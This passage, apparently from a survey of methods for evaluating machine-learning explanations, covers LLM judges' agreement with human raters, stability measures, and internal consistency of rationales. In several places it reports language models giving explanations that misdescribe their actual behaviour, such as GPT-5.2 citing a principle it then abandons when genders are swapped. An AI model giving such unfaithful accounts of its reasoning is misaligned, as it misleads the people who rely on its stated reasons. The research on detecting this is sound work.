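More recent studies show that agreement between judges and people depends heavily on the criterion, so an overall correlation like the one Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues report can hide large differences. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had judges and people grade explanations of circuits, the parts of a neural network that perform a particular task. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.86 for accuracy on the task and 0.75 for the quality of the description, but only 0.48 for whether the plan to validate the explanation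 was sound. The human annotators also agreed less with one another about the plans.

*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) found similar results for explanations of software failures. Twelve people and several judges assessed 24 explanations. The judges largely agreed with the people on whether an explanation gave the cause and pointed to an action. They agreed less on whether it was brief enough, but the people were never unanimous on that question either. When people disagree among themselves, a judge's low agreement score may be due more to the question than to the judge.

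Judges can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) had three judges rate the trustworthiness and coherence of explanations from models compressed to use less memory. On trustworthiness, the ratings from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had a correlation of 0.862, while those from Gemma3-27B had almost no correlation with either. No judge's ratings correlated significantly with those from the user study. The highest of these correlations was 0.498 with a p-value of 0.100, which implies only about 12 data points, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

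### The court cases

Namazov and colleagues compared language-model judges with a specialist. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation from the text of the case. Two programs, MaRC and ISR, then extracted the fragments of text that mattered most to the prediction. MaRC searches for a small set of words that is enough to preserve the prediction and whose removal weakens it. ISR tries several attribution methods on each case and keeps the result that affects the prediction most.

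The comparison used ten cases, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. One legal expert marked the passages that justified finding a violation. A second expert then read 30 documents, each containing only the passages from one case chosen by the first expert, MaRC or ISR. For each document, the second expert decided whether the passages supported finding a violation and whether they were sufficient to infer one. Four legal experts had developed the guidelines on 12 pilot decisions.

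The second expert rejected most of the programs' output. Nine of the ten ISR documents and seven of the ten MaRC documents failed both tests. Many fragments made little sense, such as "stated that, based" or a piece of a date. MaRC had nevertheless scored highest on two measures of faithfulness, which assess how much the fragments mattered to the classifier rather than how plausible they were.

Three language models then answered similar questions about the same documents, first without examples and then with four of the expert's assessments as a guide. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each model and the expert, with 95% confidence intervals:

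| Judge | Sufficient, no examples | Sufficient, with examples | Supports, no examples | Supports, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.40 (0.05 to 0.71) | 0.30 (0.00 to 0.60) | 0.29 (−0.04 to 0.60) | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.35) |
| Mixtral | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.53) | 0.20 (−0.14 to 0.55) | 0.03 (−0.18 to 0.29) | 0.13 (−0.13 to 0.41) |
| Gemma-2 | −0.03 (−0.35 to 0.31) | 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.53) | −0.23 (−0.55 to 0.10) | 0.15 (−0.13 to 0.42) |

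By a common convention, values between 0.2 and 0.4 count as fair agreement, and no judge scored above that range. Most of the intervals include 0, the level expected by chance. Even the best result has an interval that stretches from almost no agreement to quite strong agreement. Examples helped Gemma-2 and made Llama-3.1 worse, but the intervals overlap so much that either change could be noise.

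When Namazov and colleagues rewrote the expert's comments in more formal language, Mixtral and Gemma-2 reached a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency, but their agreement with the expert stayed at about 0.2. Anyone checking these judges only against each other would have greatly overestimated their reliability.

The figures for support are hard to interpret because the judges and the expert had different instructions. The expert decided whether the passages supported a violation. The judges decided whether the passages connected the article to the facts of the case, which is an easier standard to meet. Kappa also compares only the verdicts, not the reasons for them. In the Malayevy case, Gemma-2 and the expert counted as agreeing because both answered that the passages gave no support. But the expert's reason was that the passages were random words, while Gemma-2's answer rested on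 an error about the scope of Article 8.

The study had only one expert rater and ten underlying cases, so it cannot show how often two lawyers would disagree on the same documents. The judges were open models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They do give a reason not to assume that a judge that agrees with ordinary readers will also agree with specialists.

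### High ratings without better decisions

Even if a judge rated plausibility perfectly, highly rated explanations might not help anyone make better decisions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using a model that forecast the weekly electricity consumption of a household near Paris. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the model's SHAP values into short explanations for 60 weeks. Explanations produced this way had scored above 4 out of 5 in the team's earlier study, *From XAI to Stories* (2026), in which judges used criteria such as helpfulness and how easily a lay reader could understand the explanations.

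The readers in the new study were also GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for people. They made 2,730 judgments in five experiments and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. In each experiment, the readers saw the input data and the SHAP values, with or without the written explanation:

| Task | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Confidence without | Confidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
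| Same task, with a placebo comparison | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Predict the effect of changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Judge a new week after five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Recognise forecasts from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

None of the differences in accuracy in the first four rows was statistically significant. The placebo, an explanation written for a different week, raised confidence to 3.90, which was not significantly different from the real explanation's slightly larger effect. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of a text raised confidence, whatever its content.

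The last experiment replaced the consumption of recent weeks with values that were wrong for the season. The readers recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation, and 15% when they saw one. This was the clearest effect in the study. The explanations correctly described the SHAP values of the corrupted data, but they made absurd forecasts look reasonable.

The evidence on confidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The explanation raised confidence significantly in the placebo experiment (p = 0.002) but not in the first one (p = 0.62), although the task and the information were the same. The increase was only about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. The readers could interpret the SHAP values themselves, so they learned little from the prose. A customer who cannot read a table of SHAP values might gain more from the prose, or might be more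 easily reassured by it.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) reports that explanations made professional analysts more confident and improved their opinion of the information they had, but did not improve their performance or change how often they escalated cases.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 predicted how another model would answer related questions. In one condition, reading that model's explanation raised the share of correct predictions from 44.5% to 58.6%. Most of the gain came from GPT-4.1 attempting more of the questions (76.4% instead of 60.7%). Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 73.3% to 76.8%.

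### Where a judge can replace human raters

A judge is a reasonable substitute for people when each point on a short scale has a definition that a reader can check in the text, such as whether a letter gives a cause or names every main feature. It can also rank systems by their average clarity for general readers if some human ratings from the same task confirm the ranking. There is no comparable evidence for using a judge alone to decide whether an individual letter would convince a specialist, or for giving much weight to a one-point difference on a scale of 1 to 7. People disagree so much on matters of taste, such as brevity, that a lender would do better to set a word limit.

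Confirming that a judge matches people takes more documents than most of these studies used. The interval for Llama-3.1's best result was 0.66 wide with 30 documents. Interval width shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it would take about 120 documents. At least two people from the intended audience should rate each document, because the agreement between them shows how much agreement to expect from the judge. The documents should differ from those used to write the prompt, and they should include restated verdicts and explanations with known errors.

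Even a well-tested plausibility score would be a poor way to detect attacks on a credit model. In Baviskar's example of drift, the main reasons given before and after the attack are all sensible grounds for refusing a loan, so a judge that reads one explanation at a time could give both the same high score.

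## Stability: whether an explanation survives small changes

Every measure of stability depends on two choices: what the tester varies and what the tester compares.

For the German applicant who was refused a loan, a tester could shorten the loan from 48 to 47 months, retrain the random forest, repeat the sampling behind the SHAP values, or reword the prompt for the letter. A different explanation would mean something different in each case:

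| What the tester varies | What a changed explanation suggests |
|---|---|
| Random seed of the explanation method | The method is noisy |
| Wording of the prompt for the rationale | The language model's account depends on phrasing |
| The prediction model, by retraining it | Different models can predict about equally well for different reasons |
| The input | The model has different reasons for the new input, or the explanation method is unstable |

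The Semantic Robustness Index (SRI) varies the input, which gives the most ambiguous result.

The tester can then compare the attributions, the wording of the rationales or their meaning. A second draft of the letter might give the same reasons in entirely different words, while adding a single "not" can reverse a reason with almost no change in wording.

### Measuring the change in attributions

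Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure that later research on stability often starts from. It compares the explanation E of an input x with the explanation of a nearby input x′:

ratio = |E(x) − E(x′)| / |x − x′|

The bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers. The measure, a local Lipschitz estimate, is the largest value of the ratio over all x′ within a chosen distance of x. A high value means that a tiny change in the input can change the explanation a lot.

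In the toy loan model, the SHAP values were 0.25 for the loan length and 0.15 for the balance. Suppose that both features run from 0 to 1 and that the applicant has 0.60 and 0.20. Here are two invented neighbours:

| Neighbour's features | Distance from applicant | Neighbour's SHAP values | Change in SHAP values | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 and 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.19 and 0.23 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.60 and 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 and 0.19 | 0.05 | 5 |

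If these were the only neighbours, the estimate would be 5. The closer neighbour determines this estimate, although its SHAP values differ less from the applicant's than the other neighbour's do.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no value of the measure is ideal for every purpose, and they use it only to compare explanation methods. They tested SHAP and LIME. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the predictions for similar inputs. Both methods gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. In another test, a tiny change to a photograph of a dog moved the model's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the map of important pixels looked very different.

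The measure works less well for credit models made of decision trees. Two applicants on either side of a threshold can be almost identical and have quite different SHAP values, so the ratio has no upper limit. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) points out a similar problem in some neural networks and proposes taking the largest change in the explanation without dividing by the distance. In the toy example, the largest change is 0.10, which comes from the more distant neighbour.

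Both measures concern the worst case. But Baviskar's attack searched for the changes that most damaged the prediction, so other changes within the same limits might have disturbed the explanations far more.

### Comparing two rationales

The simplest way to compare two texts is to count shared words. The Jaccard index divides the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. "The long term raised your risk" and "The long term never raised your risk" share six of seven words, so they score 0.86, although they contradict each other. "A lengthy repayment period counted against you" means much the same as the first sentence but shares no words with it, so the pair scores 0.

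Reversals often share more words with the original sentence than paraphrases do, because people usually negate a sentence by adding or swapping a word but replace most of the words when they paraphrase it. In the test sentences about software and clinical instructions in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), typical reversals had a Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original, and full paraphrases had about 0.06.

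Sentence embeddings can recognise a paraphrase with different words, but they often miss a negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two long sentences about research grants that differ only by the words "very well" and have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces the problem partly to how researchers define similarity. Their usual scale depends mainly on topic, which a sentence shares with its negation.

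Frias examined a program that used embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same. The program was supposed to flag rewrites with a cosine similarity below 0.60, but it missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which scored 0.9608. A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, within the altered instructions' range of 0.832 to 0.9997. The program was especially poor at detecting changes from "must" to "should" and changes in quantities. A similar change in a loan letter might be from "was the main reason" to "may have been a factor".

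Some embeddings do better. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared as many words with the original, the two best models told them apart with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. But when the reversals shared many words with the original and the paraphrases shared few, as in ordinary writing, the AUROC was 0 in 13 of 18 comparisons, meaning that every reversal was rated more similar to the original than any paraphrase was. The test had only ten pairs of each kind per task, and one person labelled them.

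Natural language inference tests meaning more directly. Two texts that entail each other should mean the same thing. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) chose this test in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* because embeddings can confuse "patient has chest pain" with "patient denies chest pain". They had GPT-4o-mini reword each of 200 medical exam questions in ten ways. A rewording passed if at least two of three inference models assigned a probability of at least 0.85 to entailment in each direction and a low probability to contradiction.

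Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed. Two language model judges rejected 23 of these, and a clinician agreed with them on 15, so fewer than 1% of the rewordings that passed had changed the meaning. But GPT-4o-mini was told to preserve the meaning and probably produced few reversals, so this low rate doesn't show that the test is good at catching them. When Frias tried an inference model on the altered instructions, its AUROC was 0.831 on one set but only 0.533 on a set written in a separate session. The 95% confidence interval for the lower figure was 0.36 to 0.71, so it is also compatible with moderate skill.

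Two-way entailment can also be too strict. "Your balance of 120 marks was too low" entails "Your balance was too low", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first because it doesn't give the amount. A tester would reject the pair even though both letters give the applicant the same reason.

A judge can consider such context, but its ratings can be too generous. In *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER*, Pearson, Adnan and Abdallah (2025) asked four small language models to rate the similarity of pairs of radiology reports out of 10. Some pairs were identical. In others, a language model had negated a finding, for example by changing "back muscle spasm" to "no back muscle spasm".

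| Judge | Identical reports | Reports with a negated finding | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | 9.3 | 8.9 | 0.4 |
| BioMistral | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 0.2 |

A rating of 7.9 from BioMistral looks like a moderate difference, but the same judge gave identical reports only 8.1.

Part of the problem was that Llama 3.1 was asked to rate overall similarity. Most of each report stayed the same, so a high rating was understandable. Pearson and colleagues got better results by having Llama 3.1 classify the context of each medical term found in both reports as the same or different. They combined these classifications with penalties for missing and extra terms. On 115 pairs of real reports, the combined score matched the radiologists' score to the nearest whole number in 67% of cases, compared with 43% for Llama 3.1's direct rating. The improvement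 may be smaller on new reports, because the researchers adjusted the penalties partly to fit the radiologists' scores.

For loan letters, a judge could similarly check, for each feature, whether both letters name it, give its effect the same direction and treat it as equally important. A reversed reason would then count as a definite error instead of lowering the score by a point or less out of 10.

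### Synonym weighting

Explanations of text classifiers raise a further problem because the features are words. If a tester replaces a word in the input with a synonym, the old word can't appear in the new explanation. An exact-match measure will score the explanation as unstable even if its meaning hasn't changed.

Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, gives an example from a model that predicts a diagnosis from a patient's description. An attack changed "really sick" to "real sickly" and "worried" to "alarmed". The explanations before and after the attack each listed seven important words. Four words appeared in both lists, and the attack's substitutes replaced the other three in the second list. Four shared words out of ten distinct words give a Jaccard index of 0.40.

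Burger's remedy, synonym weighting, gives partial credit for each replaced word according to how close it is to the original. An identical word counts as 1 and an unrelated word as 0. In Burger's simplest illustration, two lists of three items share no items, so the ordinary Jaccard index is 0. But the pairs have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The weighted version divides their sum, 1.8, by the six different items to get 0.3. Burger also suggests counting each pair as one item, which gives 1.8 / 3 = 0.6.

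The score depends on the choice of denominator. The weighted score for the medical example was 0.64, which fits a denominator of ten. With that denominator, even three perfect synonyms would raise the score only to 0.70, so a harmless change would still look like substantial instability. If each pair counted as one item, perfect synonyms would score 1.

Synonym weighting greatly reduced the number of attacks that counted as successful. Burger took attacks on two sets of texts and counted a success when the similarity of the explanations fell below a threshold. The table shows success rates averaged over four thresholds:

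| Measure | Tweets, exact words | Tweets, weighted | Symptoms, exact words | Symptoms, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Spearman's footrule | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The footrule adds up how far each word moves in the ranking. Rank-biased overlap compares the lists from the top down, and the version in the table gives most weight to the first few words. It changed little, so some attacks altered the main reasons.

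The weighting probably gives too much credit in some cases. The similarities came from word embeddings, which can give even unrelated words a similarity above 0. With a thesaurus instead of embeddings, the weighted success rate for the Jaccard index was 0.34 for tweets and 0.28 for symptoms, much higher than in the table. Burger also applied the weighting only after the attacks had finished, so an attack designed to lower the weighted score might have succeeded more often.

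### The Explanation Reliability Index

In February 2026, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI), a set of scores for the stability of attributions. They start from four axioms, or requirements:

- A small change to the input should cause at most a proportionally small change in the explanation.
- If two features carry the same information, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, merging them should not change the explanation.
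- As a change to the model or the data shrinks to nothing, the score should rise smoothly to 1.
- A slight shift in the population should shift the average explanation only slightly.

The index measures drift, the average distance between the explanations before and after a change, and converts it into a score:

ERI = 1 / (1 + drift)

No drift gives a score of 1, a drift of 1 gives 0.5, and a drift of 9 gives 0.1. Unlike the measure by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, ERI describes typical changes and can hide a rare but severe one. The score can also depend on units. With an ordinary distance measure, attributions written as fractions that drift by 0.1 score 0.91, but the same attributions in percentage points drift by 10 and score 0.09.

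Separate scores cover random noise in the input (ERI-S), redundant features (ERI-R), different versions of the model (ERI-M), different populations (ERI-D) and neighbouring moments in a time series (ERI-T). Sengupta and colleagues report drift for several explanation methods on brain recordings, movement sensors and Norwegian electricity use. The formula converts the drift of SHAP into these scores:

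| Data | Noise (ERI-S) | Redundant features (ERI-R) | Time (ERI-T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Movement sensors | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Electricity use | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

SHAP was very stable over time on two datasets but not on the third, and it scored poorly for noise and redundant features on all three. Integrated gradients, another common method, scored about 0.50 for noise on all three. A single stability score would hide the difference between stability over time and stability under noise.

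Some of the results are hard to accept. Random attributions had a drift over time of less than 0.01 on every dataset, which makes them look more stable than SHAP, although random numbers should change completely from one moment to the next. SHAP's drift between model versions on the movement data is −0.29, but drift is a distance and cannot be negative. The formula turns this value into a score of 1.41 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The team's own explanation method, MCIR, has a perfect score throughout, but according to a note its drift is zero by construction, so the score is not an experimental finding.

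### Typing errors and business text

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, tested whether ordinary errors in a text change the explanation of its classification. They work at Workday, a business software company, and wanted a method for models that a company can query but not inspect.

Leave-one-out occlusion removes one word at a time and measures how much the model's confidence in its original answer falls. Suppose a model is 90% confident that "the payment failed again" is a complaint. If its confidence falls to 55% without "failed" and to 85% without "again", then "failed" has an importance of 0.35 and "again" has an importance of 0.05. A text of n words requires n + 1 queries. The flip rate is the share of texts for which the most important word changes after a perturbation.

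The perturbations swapped neighbouring letters, deleted letters, replaced words with synonyms, deleted words, shuffled nearby words, or translated the text into German and back. All except the translation had settings that affected 5%, 10% or 20% of the text. Zhang and colleagues applied 18 combinations of perturbation and severity to 200 texts from each of three public datasets of film reviews and news. With six models, this produced 64,800 comparisons.

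BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, small models that read a whole text and assign it a label. The Qwen and Llama models are decoders, which generate text word by word.

| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate when the label stayed the same | Overlap of the top five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
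| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

The decoders' average flip rate was 0.125, 73% lower than the encoders' 0.470. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the decoders were also far larger, so the study can't separate the effect of design from that of size. Explanations from the largest Llama, the most stable model, cost an estimated 636 times as much as those from BERT.

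The encoders' labels rarely changed, but the top word often did. Zhang and colleagues say that auditors of Workday's own screening systems objected to such explanations because correcting a typo could change the stated reason for a risk flag.

RoBERTa's labels never changed, even when the perturbation deleted a fifth of the words. A well-trained classifier would normally change at least a few. The model may have learned little and given nearly every text the same label, in which case its word importances would be mostly noise. Accuracy figures for the encoders would help rule this out.

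The flip rate depended heavily on the type of perturbation. Deleting words gave a rate of 0.834 for the encoders and 0.198 for the decoders, while synonyms and translation gave rates of 0.03 or less for both. But random deletion sometimes removes the most important word, and then the explanation has to change. At these settings, that would happen in up to about 12% of texts, so more than half of the decoders' flips after deletion may have been unavoidable.

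Paraphrases had a clearer effect in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*. The average similarity of SHAP explanations for BERT on film reviews fell significantly, from 0.1097 to 0.0945 (p = 0.021). However, the explanations had little in common even before the paraphrasing, which is more informative than the drop.

### When an explanation should change

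If a lender sent every refused applicant a letter saying "Your loan term was too long," the explanation would be perfectly stable, because no change to an application would alter it, but it would often be wrong. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) makes this objection to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* also notes that a constant explanation gets the best possible score on the paper's own sensitivity measure.

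Sengupta and colleagues included constant explanations in an experiment. They measured usefulness by how well a simple model could predict from the features each method ranked highest. They scored the predictions with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Explanation | Stability over time (ERI-T) | Usefulness (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions from the model's gradients | 0.21 | 0.87 |
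| Attributions that depend only on the label | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| The average attribution for every case | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| The same constant for every case | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The most useful explanation was the least stable. Sengupta and colleagues accept the objection and recommend combining ERI with a test of usefulness. *PSF-Med* (2026) recommends a similar precaution for models that answer questions about medical images. A model that ignores the image can give very consistent answers when someone rephrases the question, so a consistency test should also check whether the model relies on the image.

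Even a method that varies its explanations can be too stable. Suppose a credit model considers the applicant's balance only for loans longer than 36 months. A faithful explanation leaves out the balance for a 36-month loan, but at 37 months it may have to give the balance as the main reason. An explanation that stayed the same would be wrong in one of these cases.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this issue themselves and say the answer depends on the explanation's purpose. A developer looking for faults needs to see every influence on the prediction, including erratic ones. Someone who wants to understand the subject the model describes may need only the influences that hold across similar cases. For that reader, an explanation should perhaps be even more stable than the model.

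According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), stability should also help researchers find faithful explanations, meaning those that reflect how the model really works. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a way to improve both stability and faithfulness by averaging the explanations of many similar inputs. This works well when the explanations differ because of noise in the method. In the 36-month example, though, both applicants would receive an explanation that their balance mattered somewhat, which is false for one and an understatement for the other.

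A fairer standard is that the explanation should change when the model's reasons do. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a test of this by Wiegreffe and colleagues for models that produce a label and a written explanation together. They add increasing noise to the input and check whether the label and the explanation become unstable at similar noise levels. A constant explanation would fail as soon as the labels began to change. Passing the test is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model can reach the same label for different reasons.

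Baviskar treats a low SRI as a warning about the credit model. That makes sense only if the explanations changed because the factors behind the model's decisions changed, rather than because SHAP was noisy. Repeating the SHAP calculation on unchanged applications would show how much of the drift is sampling noise. A stronger test would use an artificial credit model with known rules, like the one with the 36-month threshold, so the tester would know which changes to an application should change the explanation.

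## Internal consistency: contradictions within and between explanations

An explanation is internally inconsistent if its sentences contradict each other, if it contradicts the prediction it explains, or if it contradicts the explanations of related cases. Stability scores do not detect these contradictions because they measure only how much an explanation changes, so an explanation that stays the same under every small change to an application can still contradict itself.

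These invented letters all explain why a lender refused a 48-month loan:

| Letter | What fits | What conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| "Your long loan term raised the risk. So did your short loan term." | Both sentences support a refusal | The sentences contradict each other |
| "Your steady job and clean record lowered the risk." | The reasons agree with each other | They support an approval |
| "We refuse every loan longer than 36 months." | The rule supports this refusal | The lender approved another applicant's 48-month loan |

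A letter that reads only "You are a bad credit risk" has none of these conflicts, because it commits the lender to almost nothing.

An explanation can give reasons for and against a decision without contradicting itself. The accurate letter to the German applicant cited the loan term against them and the credit history in their favour, and a model can weigh both. Two letters, one mentioning a low balance and the other a high one, can conflict only if they concern the same applicant. A judge may need instructions on both points.

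### Checking a single rationale

A program can look for conflicts within a rationale by splitting it into sentences and running natural language inference on every pair. A letter of six sentences has 15 pairs. This method misses conflicts that arise only when three or more sentences are combined. For example, any two of these sentences are compatible, but all three together are not: "We refuse every applicant with a balance below 200 marks." "Your balance is 120 marks." "We would have approved a shorter loan." A judge that reads the whole letter could in principle detect the conflict.

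To check a rationale against the prediction, a tester hides the prediction and has a person or a program guess it from the rationale alone. If people who read only the reasons in a loan refusal letter mostly guess that the lender approved the loan, those reasons contradict the refusal. As in RORA, the tester must discount wording that gives away the prediction, such as "We regret to inform you".

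### Contradictions between related cases

*Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can do well on that guessing test and still contradict itself from one case to the next. The model performed natural language inference on pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It wrote an explanation first, and a separate network then chose the label from the explanation alone, with 96.83% accuracy. Part of that accuracy may come from stock phrases such as "Just because X, doesn't mean Y," which people often used in the training data to explain the neutral label (neither entailment nor contradiction).

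Camburu and colleagues searched for contradictions automatically. Their program reversed one of the model's explanations, either by deleting "not" or by putting its content into a phrase typical of another label. A second network then proposed a new hypothesis that might lead the model to write the reversed explanation. The program ran the model on this hypothesis and checked whether the model's new explanation exactly matched the reversed one.

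One premise described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it generated "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The search started from 9,824 test cases and found 1,044 contradictory pairs, of which 540 were distinct. In a sample of 100 distinct pairs, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.5% of the test cases. The search probably missed others because it accepted only exact matches. But the team looked for contradictions by hand in three experiments and found none, so such contradictions may rarely occur by chance.

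A contradiction shows that something is wrong without showing what. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers two questions about the same photograph and explains one answer by the presence of a dog and the other by its absence. The model may have detected the dog while answering only one of the questions, in which case both explanations would accurately describe a faulty process. Similarly, a lender that finds contradictory letters still has to work out whether the letters or the credit model is at fault.

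### What a rationale implies for a changed case

Most conflicts between cases are less direct. If a letter gives the 48-month term as the main reason for a refusal, the applicant will expect a 24-month loan to look less risky. A tester can shorten the term to 24 months, run the credit model again and see whether the predicted risk falls. This tests what researchers call counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets someone predict the model's output for a changed input.

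Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a BLT was hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, do not commonly eat pork. When asked whether pork belly was hard to find there, it answered no.

For each explanation, language models wrote ten related yes-or-no questions. Three people then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. Precision excludes questions with no implied answer and is the share of the rest on which the model gave the implied answer. This exclusion matters for credit letters too. "Your loan term raised the risk" does not imply that the lender would approve a shorter loan, because the other reasons might be enough for a refusal.

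GPT-4's precision was 81.1% when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained its answer afterwards. GPT-3.5's precision was about 77% in both conditions. To check the method, Chen and colleagues also made the models defend the answer they had rejected. Precision for these explanations was 38.2%, compared with 83.4% for normal explanations of the same kind, so the test detects explanations that misdescribe a model's behaviour.

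Precision had almost no correlation with people's ratings of plausibility (0.021). The raters agreed with each other much more (0.376), so noise in the ratings cannot explain the result. A convincing letter may therefore predict the credit model's other decisions no better than an unconvincing one.

### Consistent arguments for wrong answers

A rationale can fully support its conclusion even when the conclusion is wrong. For example, one could argue that a lender should refuse a 48-month loan because it leaves more time for something to go wrong, or approve it because it keeps the monthly payments low. Neither argument contradicts itself or its conclusion.

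In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) tested whether consistency could still help identify the right answer. The title refers to a philosophical account of reasoning in which people choose the hypothesis that would best explain the facts. GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 were given cause-and-effect questions with two possible answers, and explained each answer in a series of if-then steps. GPT-3.5 then translated the steps into a formal language, and an explanation counted as consistent if a logic program found that its steps proved the answer.

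Explanations of right and wrong answers were consistent about equally often. Choosing between them by consistency alone gave the right answer in 51% to 55% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually added extra premises that made a wrong answer follow. Explanations of wrong answers had on average 6% more steps, brought in 10% more new concepts, and contained more hedging. Choosing by a score that combined consistency, these differences and the strength of each if-then step gave the right answer in 70% to 77% of cases.

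These models are now several generations old, but stronger models should find it even easier to build a valid argument for either side. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (originally titled *Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations*), Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) used a different measure of consistency on newer models, and it also scored almost the same for right and wrong answers.

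### Agreement between predictions and explanations since 2025

Admoni and colleagues compared the words in a question that influenced a model's answer with those that influenced its explanation. They collected about 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two small Llama models and computed attributions for both. They scored consistency as the cosine similarity or rank correlation between the two lists of attributions, the same formulas used in the Semantic Robustness Index (SRI).

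Average rank correlations were only 0.11 to 0.22 when the attributions came from LIME, and they differed by at most 0.011 between right and wrong answers. With another attribution method, layer integrated gradients, the averages were 0.39 to 0.46. Given five explanations of the same answer, the two methods ranked the same one best about 20% of the time, as often as random choice would. Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to write explanations with higher scores, but the gains under one attribution method mostly did not carry over to the other.

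Their score does not test for logical conflict. An explanation that depends heavily on the words "48-month term" could get a high score whether it counts the term for or against the applicant.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, returned to changed cases and added a baseline that precision lacks. A reader who knows a model's answer to one case can often guess its answer to a similar case without any explanation. They therefore measured how much of the remaining error an explanation removed:

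gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9/30, or 30%.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, including predictions of people's income and of whether bank customers would respond to a marketing campaign. Most pairs consisted of real records that differed in at most two features, and five language models acted as the readers. The gain was between 11% and 37%, depending on the model that wrote the explanations. When a different model that had given the same answer wrote the explanations, the gain was only 1.7 to 4.3 points lower. Much of the benefit therefore came from a sensible account of the answer, and only a little came from any information a model has about itself.

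In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women.

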